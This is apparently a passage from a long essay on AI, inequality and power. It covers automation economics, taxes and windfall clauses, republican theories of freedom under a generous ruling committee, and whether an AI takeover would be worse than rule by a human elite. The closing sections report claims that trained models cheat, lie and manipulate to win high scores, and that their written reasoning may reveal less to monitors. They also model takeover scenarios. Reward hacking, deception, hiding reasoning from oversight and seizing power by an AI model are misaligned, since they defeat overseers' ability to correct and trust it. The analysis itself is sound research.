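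The model distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level while everything else expands. Energy production is probably a bottleneck and live entertainment supplementary. Machines eventually do at least some of the work in every bottleneck. If people alone did one of them, its output would stay fixed and hold back growth, so moving some compute there would be worthwhile. People may keep some of the supplementary work, or work alongside machines in the bottlenecks.

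A worker in this economy earns at most the value of the compute needed to replace them. That value is more than zero, because compute used to replace a cook cannot be used for anything else.

Suppose one unit of compute produces one unit of output, and everyone's combined work saves 100 units of compute. With 900 units of compute, output is 1,000, wages total 100 and the labour share is 10%. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000, but wages still total 100 and the labour share is 1%. As compute grows, the labour share approaches zero even though nobody's pay falls.

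This could take years, even with AGI. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for the world's computing capacity and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. Computers would catch up in about 12 years if they needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work and their capacity grew 2.6 times a year, as AI computing power did in the year to mid-2026. More efficient programs would shorten this, and the estimate of computing capacity dates from 2023, so it is already too low.

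Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to an island and produced things the old way, they would make as much there as 1% of workers did before AGI. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been producing, which in a competitive market equals their pay. If the island produced more than the value of that pay, the move would raise total output. The model assumes that markets already arrange production to maximise output, so this cannot happen, and the workers' pay must be at least as high as it was before AGI.

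However, the argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also requires land or minerals, the islanders have to outbid the machines' owners for them. Restrepo acknowledges this and replies that the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But most people own their own labour and very little land, so the reply holds for humanity as a whole but doesn't protect everyone.

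The comparison is also with an economy that has no compute. In their *Discussion* of the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's model also allows sudden losses. If the need for better algorithms limits automation, a profession's pay includes a premium for doing something no machine can do, and pay drops as soon as a machine can do the profession's last remaining task.

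Thompson and colleagues raise another objection, which bears directly on the fifth premise. The model assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add to output. If the owners of AI had overwhelming political power, they might change the rules so that workers received less. The optimistic result therefore depends on competitive markets and enforceable contracts, and someone with the power to abolish these could prevent it.

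### Capital in the 22nd century

Even if workers do not become poorer, the owners of machines may become far richer. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and labour became more valuable. This limited inequality, much as Allen's process did in Britain. Piketty's account requires capital to be a good substitute for labour, and a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that it was not, at least in the United States. But robots that can use hammers and build more robots do not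 need workers, so their owners could keep accumulating capital without lowering their returns or raising wages.

What people own would then determine what they receive. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. Much of poorer households' wealth is in their homes, which contribute nothing to making robots. Many of the fastest-growing companies are also private, which shuts small investors out. Private firms' share of corporate capital in the United States rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025.

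Small differences in returns would compound. If a rich family's capital grows by 10% a year and a poorer family's by 7%, the ratio of the rich family's capital to the poorer family's quadruples in 50 years. The poorer family's capital still grows about 29-fold over that time, so a family with a modest number of shares might do very well in absolute terms. The families most at risk are those with nothing to invest. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

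Countries would face a similar problem. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones because better equipment makes their many workers much more productive. If machines did the work, a country's income would depend on how much capital it started with. Oil and minerals would help poor countries only a little, since natural resources earn about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

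This account also explains why Nordhaus's estimate is only somewhat reassuring. Trammell and Patel note that most of the profits from a new technology have usually gone to the owners of whatever complements it rather than to its developers. AI developers might therefore keep very little while the owners of capital in general receive nearly everything.

### The replies

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the essay's claim that labour's share of income will go to zero from its claim that a global progressive tax on capital is then almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, and economists have questioned both.

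The usual objection to the first claim is that people will still want other people to provide some services. Thompson and colleagues point out that no amount of compute could replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They also note that as people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment. If output grew tenfold and people spent even 10% of it on services that only humans could provide, the labour share would be at least 10% and workers would be better off than before.

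Trammell and Patel answer that machines need only offer something close enough to the human version that people don't shift a growing share of their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. This depends on future tastes, and nobody has good evidence about those. If the objection is right, many workers would earn their living from the preferences of the rich, who might pay a human violinist well but could later lose interest.

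A second objection concerns the kind of tax. After the economist Tom Holden pressed the point, Trammell and Patel added that a consumption tax could also equalise what people have left to spend. In January 2026 they conceded that, in a simple model of such an economy, a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would not discourage saving. But capital would still become more concentrated, because the tax takes the same proportion from everyone. They therefore prefer a progressive tax on capital if the aim is to spread power as well as income.

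The third objection, made by one commenter on the essay, is that AI systems would understand new kinds of investment better than people and would gradually acquire nearly all the capital. The descendants of today's rich would then lose out along with everyone else. That possibility is a problem for Trammell and Patel's forecast, but it gives people who own nothing no reason to expect to benefit.

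None of these replies shows that markets alone would give everyone a decent income, but together they make it less likely that a tax on capital is the only remedy.

### Taxes, funds and ownership

Taxes on capital are the most direct way to share the gains. Trammell and Patel think they would be easier to justify in an automated economy, since the state would no longer need to reward hard work, but harder to collect. Robot factories could go almost anywhere because, unlike today's factories, they would not need skilled workers nearby, and high returns would let investors move quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, then one raises its tax and the investor puts all new investment in the other. It would take nearly a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one if returns were 5% a year, but less than a year if they were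 100%.

Land can't move, but a tax on natural resources could currently raise at most about 5% of income, which would do little to reduce inequality. In the worst row of the table above, though, it would barely cover the 4% of output that workers needed to be no worse off.

The record of international agreement on taxation is discouraging. Around 140 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, and dozens have put it into law. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt companies based in the United States, which include most of the leading AI developers, from the tax's main cross-border rules. No group of countries has adopted a progressive tax on capital of the kind Piketty proposed.

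Writing in Mint in 2026, the economist Kaushik Basu calls for a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the money going to people below a certain income. He wants the tax mainly because he thinks that a handful of very rich people with powerful AI systems could end democracy, and that smaller fortunes would give them less power. But he does not explain how governments would collect the tax from people who may already be too powerful to tax, which suggests that its timing matters a great deal.

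Public wealth funds avoid some of this difficulty, because a government that owns shares receives its part of the profits without taxing anyone. Norway's fund is the best-known example. Restrepo suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which compute is a public resource and everyone receives the returns. The United States government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, but it did not set up a fund to pay citizens a dividend from it. A public fund may spread income, but it also gives whoever runs the government more control over the economy.

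Giving people shares would spread both benefits and control. A 2025 American law provides $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in a fund that tracks the stock market. This resembles the "baby bonus" that Trammell and Patel suggest, but it is small. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. The fund also leaves out private companies, where Trammell and Patel expect some of the fastest growth.

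*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that the people who produce information bargain with AI companies as a group. One journalist who withholds an article has no effect on a company that trains its models on millions of them. An organisation that represented most journalists could demand payment and set conditions on how companies used their work. The proposal would require governments to confirm that such alliances do not break competition law. Unlike people who receive charity, members of these alliances would have something to withhold, but only while companies need new information from people.

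### The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap

Under some proposals, AI companies would commit to sharing their profits before they become rich. *The Windfall Clause*, published in 2020 by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that companies sign a legally binding promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits, meaning those above a set fraction of world output. For example, if a clause claimed half of all profits above 1% of world output, and world output were $110 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $1.1 trillion of annual profit. A company that made $1.5 trillion would owe $200 billion.

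Signing such a clause would cost a company almost nothing today, because no company has ever made that much money. Companies may also be most willing to make the promise while they think it will probably never apply. But as of late 2026, no leading AI company appears to have adopted one.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. In 2019 it set up a company under the control of its non-profit and limited the first investors' return to 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond the limit would go to the non-profit. In October 2025 it reorganised and abolished the limit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

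Whether this was a loss for the public depends on how large the profits become. Ignore the extra shares and the lower limits that applied to later investors, and suppose that investors put in 1 unit altogether:

| Total paid out | Non-profit's part with the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 13 |
| 135 | 35 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 260 |

The shares are worth more to the non-profit if the company has ordinary success. The cap was worth more in the extreme case where one company earned a large part of the world's income, which is also when people without work would most need the money. The 26% stake is still huge, but the foundation's board decides how to spend it, and the public neither elects the board nor has any right to a payment.

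### Receiving a transfer and enforcing one

Two people who receive the same payment can be in very different positions if only one of them has a right to it. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the company's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That money may do an enormous amount of good if they keep the pledge, but the people who would have received it can do nothing if a founder backs out.

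A contract is stronger than a pledge because a court can enforce it. But a Windfall Clause would apply only to a company richer than most countries, and a court's ability to make such a company pay would depend on the police and on who controlled them. An ordinary tax has the same weakness if the taxpayer can threaten the government or move beyond its reach.

Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep a say even if nobody needed their work, because they could do serious damage, for example with engineered viruses. They do not recommend blackmail, and they hope for a system that spreads enough power to demand a say without putting the world at risk. The commenter who expected AI systems to acquire the capital also rejected the idea that the ability to do damage would preserve people's say. A virus endangers people more than it endangers a state that runs on machines, and a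 government that feared its citizens would have a strong motive to watch them closely or reduce their number.

Voting is a less dangerous way to enforce a transfer. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it from about $2,050 to about $1,020 per person. A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled against them. The constitution protected the fund's capital, but the dividend depended on what the legislature and the governor approved each year. Alaskans could not compel the state to pay, but in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend. He failed because the legislators, whom Alaskans had also elected, wanted to spend some of the money on public services. If a private owner had been paying the same dividend, the recipients would have had no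 vote in that dispute.

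## Whether people cared for by a few controllers are free

A person who lived entirely on a private owner's dividend might have everything they needed but no say over whether it continued. The sixth premise of the argument about the elite is that such dependence makes people less free even when the controllers are generous. This premise is hardest to defend when the elite does nothing wrong. Suppose a committee of 300 people directs the machines that produce nearly everything. It gives everyone else a good house, excellent medical care and a rising income. People may travel, marry, publish and criticise the committee as they like, and it has never punished anyone for it. But nobody outside the committee can vote it out, sue it or stop its machines.

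### The kindly master

Whether these people are free depends on what freedom is. Many philosophers define it as non-interference, meaning that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Philip Pettit counts four things as interference: removing an option, replacing it with another (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. The committee does none of them, so its dependants should count as very free on this definition.

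Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another in a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if they never use it. Philosophers call this view republican because it goes back to the Roman Republic, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit explained the Roman idea as being free of a "boss". A slave with a kindly master may do whatever he likes all day, but only with the master's permission. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire people for speaking out about the government but chooses not to, so the staff can speak only because the employer lets them.

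The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes two cases that are awkward for the rival view that freedom is non-interference. On that view, a slave becomes freer if he learns to read his master's moods and flatter him, because the master then interferes with him less each year. A colony that wins independence from a neglectful empire becomes less free if its new government passes more laws than the empire did. Someone could accept both conclusions and say that the slave gained only comfort besides the added freedom, and the colonists gained only pride. But Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that he hated slavery itself, "not its mere incidents".

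Pettit is concerned with people's basic liberties, not with every inequality of power. These liberties are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as whom to associate with and where to live. People have enough protection in these choices when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The committee's dependants fail this "eyeball test" even if they all feel at ease, because the test depends on whether they have good reason for fear or deference, not on how they feel.

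### Nozick's tale of the slave

A vote might end domination even if kindness does not. In *The Tale of the Slave*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine being a slave whose position improves in nine stages.

| Stage | The slave's position | Who has power over the slave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A brutal master beats the slave on a whim | The master |
| 2 | The master beats the slave only for breaking stated rules, and allows some free time | The master |
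| 3 | The master shares things out among his slaves by need, merit and so on | The master |
| 4 | The slaves work for him three days a week and have four to themselves | The master |
| 5 | They may work anywhere for wages if they send him three-sevenths, but he can change the share, recall them in an emergency and forbid risky activities | The master |
| 6 | The master lets 10,000 other slaves decide all these matters by vote | The 10,000 |
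| 7 | The slave may try to persuade the 10,000 before they vote | The 10,000 |
| 8 | The 10,000 will count the slave's vote if they are tied, which has never happened | The 10,000 |
| 9 | The 10,000 add the slave's vote to their own | The 10,000 and the slave |

Nozick then asks which step made this no longer the tale of a slave. By stage 5, the master interferes far less but still dominates the slave almost as much, because he could take back every improvement. The generous committee belongs at stage 5, although its terms are far better. At stage 6, Nozick writes, the slave gets a "10,000-headed master" in place of the old one, provided that the old master cannot reclaim his power.

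Stages 8 and 9 look different, but in both the slave's vote decides the result only when the other 10,000 split evenly. Anyone who thinks the vote makes the slave free at stage 9 should therefore say the same about stage 8, where nobody has ever opened the slave's ballot. Nozick says that the 10,000 have committed themselves to the procedure at stage 8, which counts against the objection that they are doing the slave a favour.

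The vote carries very little power in either case. If each of the 10,000 decides by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a tie is about 0.8%. If each is 51% likely to vote yes, it is about 0.1%. With 10 million other voters, those chances fall to about 1 in 4,000 and to a number with more than 800 zeros after the decimal point. According to a guide to Nozick's work by Essential Scholars (2023), his point is that having a say does not help, since only the majority's decision carries weight.

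Pettit can accept that a single vote gives a person almost no control, because he does not rely on it alone. He distinguishes three powers that a state could use to dominate its citizens. A right to leave removes the power to keep people in by force. General and stable laws, applied by independent courts, remove the power to single people out. Elections and the means to challenge decisions in court, in the media and on the streets limit the power to choose laws regardless of what citizens think. Under Pettit's "tough-luck test", people who lose from a decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, should have good reason to think that they were merely unlucky and that the decision did not depend on anyone's hostility.

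The vote is the only one of these protections that Nozick's slave has. Even at stage 9, the 10,000 could forbid this one person to climb mountains, or take half of this person's wages and nobody else's. On Pettit's account, the person is therefore a slave at every stage Nozick describes, and domination would end only at later ones.

Niko Kolodny, a critic of the republicans, objects that a people strong enough to control the state would itself dominate every citizen. Pettit replies that the people are more like a team that can carry out only the plans it already has than a council that can form new plans for any situation. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can together avoid collisions, but they have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. Likewise, citizens can elect and dismiss a government without having a joint plan for persecuting a fellow citizen.

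This reply works for ordinary elections but not for Nozick's 10,000, who can discuss and decide anything. Obedient AI might make a real public more like them. If citizens could vote on any instruction and machines would carry it out at once, a majority could readily attack anyone it chose. Giving everyone an equal vote over the machines would then not end domination unless the majority were prevented from giving some instructions.

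### Lewis on those who shape later generations

A voter at least brings their own opinions to the vote. C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and novelist, was concerned with rulers who could decide what those opinions would be. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he argues that man's power over nature is really power over other people, and his examples are the aeroplane, the wireless and contraception. Buying a flight gives a passenger no power of his own, because the people who own or sell the aeroplanes can refuse to carry him. He may also be the target of other people's bombs and broadcasts. Contraception gives the living power over later generations, whom nobody can consult.

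Lewis thinks that most writers on society forget about time. Each generation shapes the next, but so far with little success, because children resist and educational theories mostly fail. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later people would be weaker than their ancestors. However good their machines were, someone else would already have decided how they would use them. Only a small minority of that generation would make these decisions, and Lewis imagines a few hundred people ruling billions.

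He calls these people the Conditioners. Earlier teachers passed on moral standards that they had inherited and had to obey themselves. Lewis calls these standards the Tao and thinks cultures all over the world have shared them. The Conditioners instead decide what kind of conscience other people will have. They cannot use their own sense of duty as a guide, because they also have to decide whether people should go on having one. They can only follow whichever impulse is strongest, and their impulses come from heredity, digestion and chance. Lewis does not assume that they are wicked, but he thinks any happiness they gave people would be a matter of luck.

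Much of this depends on his view that a person who regards morality as a product of nature has no reason left to prefer kindness to cruelty. Many philosophers would disagree. A mother who learns why evolution made her love her children still has reasons to feed them, and a Conditioner might care about people in the same way.

A more modest version of the argument does not depend on the Tao. People can normally judge a ruler by standards that the ruler did not choose. If the rulers design the consciences of everyone who will judge them, a favourable verdict is no evidence that they ruled well. Public control would be only a partial remedy because, as Lewis points out, even a world state would give majorities power over minorities, and living people power over those not yet born.

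### Engineered contentment

Kaczynski's "good shepherds", who treat anyone dissatisfied until they are content, are Conditioners on a smaller scale. The philosopher Jon Elster studied a milder process, in which people's preferences adapt to their circumstances without anyone planning it. His main example was the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster argued that satisfied wants are a poor measure of how well a society treats people if a lack of opportunities has shaped those wants.

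Suppose a woman wants ten things and has four of them. The committee could satisfy all her wants by providing the other six, or by getting her to stop wanting them. A measure that counts only the share of wants satisfied goes from 40% to 100% either way, and the second method may take far fewer resources. If freedom meant doing whatever one happens to want, the committee could also make people free by changing their wants. IEET's *Freedom*, an article on Pettit's theory, mentions a prisoner who adjusts his wishes to match the warden's, and by that definition he would become free while still in his cell.

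But all preferences have causes, and parents shape their children's from birth. People can also change their own tastes on purpose, as smokers do when they train themselves to dislike cigarettes. The shepherds' case differs because they shape other people's preferences, the shaping protects their own position, and their patients cannot refuse it. Compulsory treatment obviously interferes with people, so a defender of freedom as non-interference can condemn it without relying on the republican view.

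The wrong is harder to identify if the shepherds shape people from infancy. Pettit's definition covers lies about a person's options and manipulation of how that person understands them. But a child raised to have no interest in politics may understand every option correctly and not want any of the political ones. Nobody has removed, replaced or misrepresented any option. Pettit can still say that the adult lives under the committee's power, but Lewis better explains what is wrong with the upbringing, which is that it also takes away the person's means of objecting to that power.

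Controllers may not need to engineer people's contentment. In *Into the darkness?*, Bertram (2026) fears that AI could bring endless tyranny even if humanity survives it. He thinks most people have already given up their privacy quite happily in exchange for algorithms that serve their wants better. If so, the controllers could collect all the information they needed to manipulate people without threatening them.

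### Protected and powerless

Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, the essayist Ruxandra Teslo wrote in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that people there commonly welcome such a future. A man who builds AI at a large laboratory told her that he expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this, but he thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

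Teslo objects that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented. She also sees no satisfying account of how people without work would remain useful to one another. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports her further objection that permanently transferring authority could stop later generations from making their own choices.

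Teslo is writing about rule by AI, but her points about democracy and consent apply equally to the committee of 300. The point about consent is harder for a defender of the committee to answer, because even if everyone alive voted to put it in charge forever, their grandchildren would not have agreed.

Welfarists, who hold that only the quality of people's lives ultimately matters, can reply that most people in history have lived under rulers they could not remove, and most were also poor and lost children to disease. Many parents would choose the committee's world for a child over a poor and violent democracy. Welfarists can also compare two worlds in which everybody does, feels and receives exactly the same things from birth to death. The only difference is that the public in the first world could have dismissed the committee, though it never wanted to. If no one's life goes differently,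 it is hard to say who is worse off in the second world.

Our revulsion at the kindly master is also less decisive than it looks. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined". Slavery involves violence, theft, humiliation and broken families, and people who imagine a kindly master may not leave all of that out.

Republicans answer that living at someone's mercy is bad in itself, but they can accept that other things matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats freedom from domination as one good among several. The relationship between parents and children is among the most valuable that people have, even though children live under their parents' power. That power need not be part of what makes the relationship valuable, since laws that gave children rights against their parents made childhood better. A republican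 can likewise admit that the committee's dependants live well, and add that they would live better if they could dismiss it. Unlike children, the dependants also never outgrow the power they live under.

Richard Arneson defends democracy as a means to good and just results, and denies that anyone has a basic right to a share of political power. He argues that a vote, unlike the freedom to choose one's religion, is power over other people, and that nobody is entitled to such power unless it leads to good results. On this view, if the committee governed better than an elected parliament would, excluding everybody else would not wrong them.

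An instrumentalist still has to weigh the risks. Suppose life under democracy is worth 100 a year and life under the committee 110, but each year there is a 1% chance that the committee turns cruel for good, after which life is worth nothing. The expected value after t years is 110 × 0.99ᵗ, which drops below 100 in the tenth year. Democracies can collapse too, so the instrumentalist has to compare how likely each failure is and whether people could still undo it. Nobody could do this from the committee's good record alone. Instrumentalists who took these risks seriously might well demand a way to remove the committee, as insurance.

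### Improbable interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue against the republicans that a master's unused power reduces freedom only as far as it makes interference probable. On their view, talk of domination is an obscure way of describing how secure people are against interference. Suppose the committee's dependants have 100 important choices, and there is a 0.1% chance that it will block each one. They can expect 99.9 to remain open, whereas a democracy whose laws rule out three of the same choices leaves 97. Carter and Kramer can also point out that laws only make interference less likely, since burglars and corrupt policemen exist. If people can accept the small risk that remains under the law, it is unclear why an equally small risk from a committee should be intolerable.

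Republican theorists reply that a master is a worry both because he might interfere and because he has the power to do so. Good character makes interference less likely but leaves him with the power, so they conclude that the remedy is to reduce that power, not to improve his character. This does not settle the disagreement, because Carter and Kramer deny that the power alone is a reason to worry.

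Republicans have a stronger argument when they ask what keeps the probability low. A burglary victim can call the police, whose help does not depend on liking the victim. The committee's dependants can rely only on its continued goodwill and that of its successors. If the committee has a 0.1% chance of turning on people each year, the chance that it does so within a century is about 9.5%. At 1% a year, it is about 63%. Carter and Kramer could accept these figures. Their theory would then give the same practical advice as the republicans' in most cases, and would differ only about a committee that was certain to stay kind.

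### Inferiority instead of domination

Kolodny accepts that something is wrong with the position of the slave but explains it differently. As Pettit reports the view, every person has a claim not to stand beneath another in a social hierarchy. Inferiority is objectionable when it is untempered. An inequality of power matters less if it is brief, easy to escape or limited to certain contexts, or if the parties are equals in some deeper way.

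Kolodny thinks republicans see domination everywhere. Any group of your neighbours could join forces against you, so if the possibility of interference is enough for domination, everybody is always dominated. Pettit replies that a dominating group might form even if no existing group is able to interfere. Customers in a café who are all hostile racists dominate a newcomer only if each knows that the others would back him up. The 300 committee members need nobody to join them, and they know what their machines can do, so they dominate people by Pettit's stricter test as well.

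Inferiority, unlike domination, requires someone to notice the difference in power. It arises when the stronger party uses or welcomes its power, or when the weaker party submits. Feeling grateful for the stronger party's kindness counts as submission, so contented people who thank the committee for their houses would be its inferiors, while people who had never heard of the committee might not be.

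Pettit thinks this has some odd consequences. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by having complete goodwill toward her and regretting his legal powers, and Nora could solve it by refusing to defer to him. The weaker party might even be to blame for not being defiant. Kolodny does ask for more than goodwill from people who run a state. In his view, they must act for impersonal reasons, live under their own decisions and answer to citizens. Pettit thinks it is unclear whether other people are supposed to force them to do so.

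Kolodny's theory also applies only to relations between natural persons, so on his view neither a company nor a machine could make anyone its inferior. If the 300 retired and left their machines in charge, his objection would no longer apply, though Pettit's might.

### What each theory requires of controllers

| Theory | What controllers must do | Could the generous committee comply and keep its power? |
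|---|---|---|
| Freedom as non-interference | Leave people's choices alone | Yes |
| Carter and Kramer | Make interference very improbable | Yes, if its successors are as restrained |
| Welfarism | Give people good lives | Yes, though welfarists disagree about engineered contentment |
| Instrumentalism | Govern better than any alternative, counting the risks | Only if there is good evidence that it does |
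| Kolodny | Serve impersonal reasons, obey their own rules and answer to others | Perhaps, if it gives up some of its power |
| Lewis | Obey moral standards that they did not invent, and pass them on | Yes, but nobody could make it do so |
| Freedom as non-domination | Accept limits that they cannot remove | No |

Republicans disagree about what those limits have to be. Some think power stops being arbitrary once effective and publicly known rules reliably control it. On this view, a committee bound by such rules would not dominate people even if they had no vote. But the rules would have to hold even when the committee wanted to break them, and they would not bind a committee that could reprogram every machine that enforces them. Pettit and others think the people affected must control the power themselves. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to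 return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob has power over Andrea without being her master, because he is following her instructions. Similarly, the committee would need instructions from the public, and the public would need to be able to take back the power it had given.

Even with good laws, citizens may find it difficult to contest the decisions of a few controllers. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Rost is writing about rule by AI, but a committee advised by superintelligence would have a similar advantage over citizens, who cannot contest a decision they have no means of understanding.

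The committee would also have to give people an enforceable right to their income. Pettit says a state has a duty to support people whose skills a new technology has made redundant, partly so that nobody can exploit their need. Some republicans favour an unconditional basic income because it leaves officials no discretion over who receives it.

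## Whether control by a few humans is better than control by AI

People might prefer rule by a generous committee of 300 to rule by machines that nobody could stop, even if the committee would leave everyone else unfree. Research that makes AI controllable could keep the machines from taking over, but it could also give the committee its power. Whether the research is worth doing depends on how bad each result would be and how likely a few people are to end up in charge.

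### Three outcomes

Under broad human control, the public can direct, correct and stop the most powerful AI systems, while under narrow human control only an elite can. Under AI control, the systems hold lasting power and no human can overrule them.

Suppose that uncontrollable AI always ends in AI control, while controllable AI ends in narrow control with probability q and in broad control otherwise. Making AI controllable then raises the expected value of the future if

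(1 − q) × value of broad control + q × value of narrow control > value of AI control.

If broad control is worth 1, narrow control −0.5 and AI control 0, the left side is 1 − 1.5q, which is positive when q is below two thirds. With these values, controllable AI would be a good bet even if narrow control were somewhat more likely than broad control.

The values are invented, and different ones can reverse the answer. Broad control is worth 1 in every row of this table:

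| Value of narrow control | Value of AI control | Controllable AI is better if q is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | anything |
| −0.5 | 0 | below 67% |
| −9 | 0 | below 10% |
| −99 | 0 | below 1% |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | below 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | below 75% |

If narrow control is mildly good and AI control means extinction, worth 0, people should want controllable AI no matter how likely it is that an elite would control it. But a ruler who tortured people for centuries might be far worse than extinction. If that outcome is worth −99, even a 2% chance of it would make narrow control worse than extinction in expectation. The last two rows cover cases where AI treats people fairly well, and there even a mildly good elite could be worse than AI control.

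The formula also assumes that AI would certainly take over without the research. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Suppose the chance is exactly 50%, and an elite would control the AI in 20% of the remaining cases, a little below the 23% that nonplus forecast for control by fewer than 25 people. With the original values of 1, −0.5 and 0, the expected value is 0.5 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.2) = 0.35.

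If research cuts the chance of an AI takeover to 10% and q stays at 20%, the expected value rises to 0.63. But if the same research makes AI so obedient that q rises to 50%, the expected value falls to 0.225, even though q is still well below two thirds. The research does more harm than good once it pushes q above about 41%. This example illustrates the dilemma between misaligned and misused AGI, and it shows why alignment researchers need to know how their methods affect q as well as the chance of a takeover.

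### Davidson's comparison

Tom Davidson, who also worked on the report about AI-enabled coups, leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person or a small group (*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, 2025). He calls the piece a rough research note and is not very confident in it.

Davidson first compares the average AI system with the average human. Evolution favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and people often benefit from selfishness in their own lifetimes too. Developers reward AI models for appearing helpful, honest and harmless, and can watch them far more closely than parents or police can watch anyone. Davidson thought the models of early 2025 were already nicer, more patient and more honest than people.

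This was a reasonable claim about the chatbots of the time, but it is less convincing now. Christiano argued in November 2026 that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Close monitoring may also become harder. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that models' written reasoning may reveal less as they do more computation without writing it down.

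Davidson foresaw part of this problem. He expected developers to train future systems mostly on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing software. That training could instil a drive to make progress every minute, or an aversion to anything not strictly necessary for the task. If a system with those drives ran the world, it might do little that people would value, though Davidson still expected some effects of the kinder training to last.

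The average AI system may also be a poor guide to one that seizes power. Suppose we could score everyone's values from 0 to 100, and only those who score below 30 would take over if they could. Human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. AI scores follow one with a higher average, 70, but a standard deviation of 30, because nobody knows how training will turn out. The humans who would seize power then score about 26 on average, and the AI systems that would do so score about 16. So AI systems could have much better values than humans on average, while those that would seize power have worse values than the humans who would.

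Davidson presents this argument himself, then gives reasons to doubt it. He thinks that whether an agent seizes power depends less on its long-term goals than on whether it respects law, property and other people's freedom. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept correction, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals. He also doubts the goals would be alien, because he expects AI systems to learn much the same concepts as people.

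The same kind of selection applies to humans. Most people would not stage a coup, and Davidson expects those who would to be unusually self-obsessed, manipulative and low in empathy. Some might be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely with an AI system. He also thinks humans are more likely to make disastrous mistakes, for example in dealing with threats, but he grants that a ruler advised by AI could avoid them just as well.

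Davidson notes, in favour of human rulers, that many bad people behave badly because they gain from it. A person who already had the whole world and more wealth than he could use would have less reason to mistreat anyone. Evolution also made people kind as well as selfish, though Davidson does not discuss this. It favoured parents who loved their children and people who stood by their friends. Even a ruthless ruler probably cares about somebody, and in a rich enough economy a little concern could do others a lot of good. If output had grown a thousandfold, a ruler could keep 99% of it and still leave everyone else ten times what the whole world produces today. An AI system with no concern for people could leave them with nothing because it had another use for the land and sunlight.

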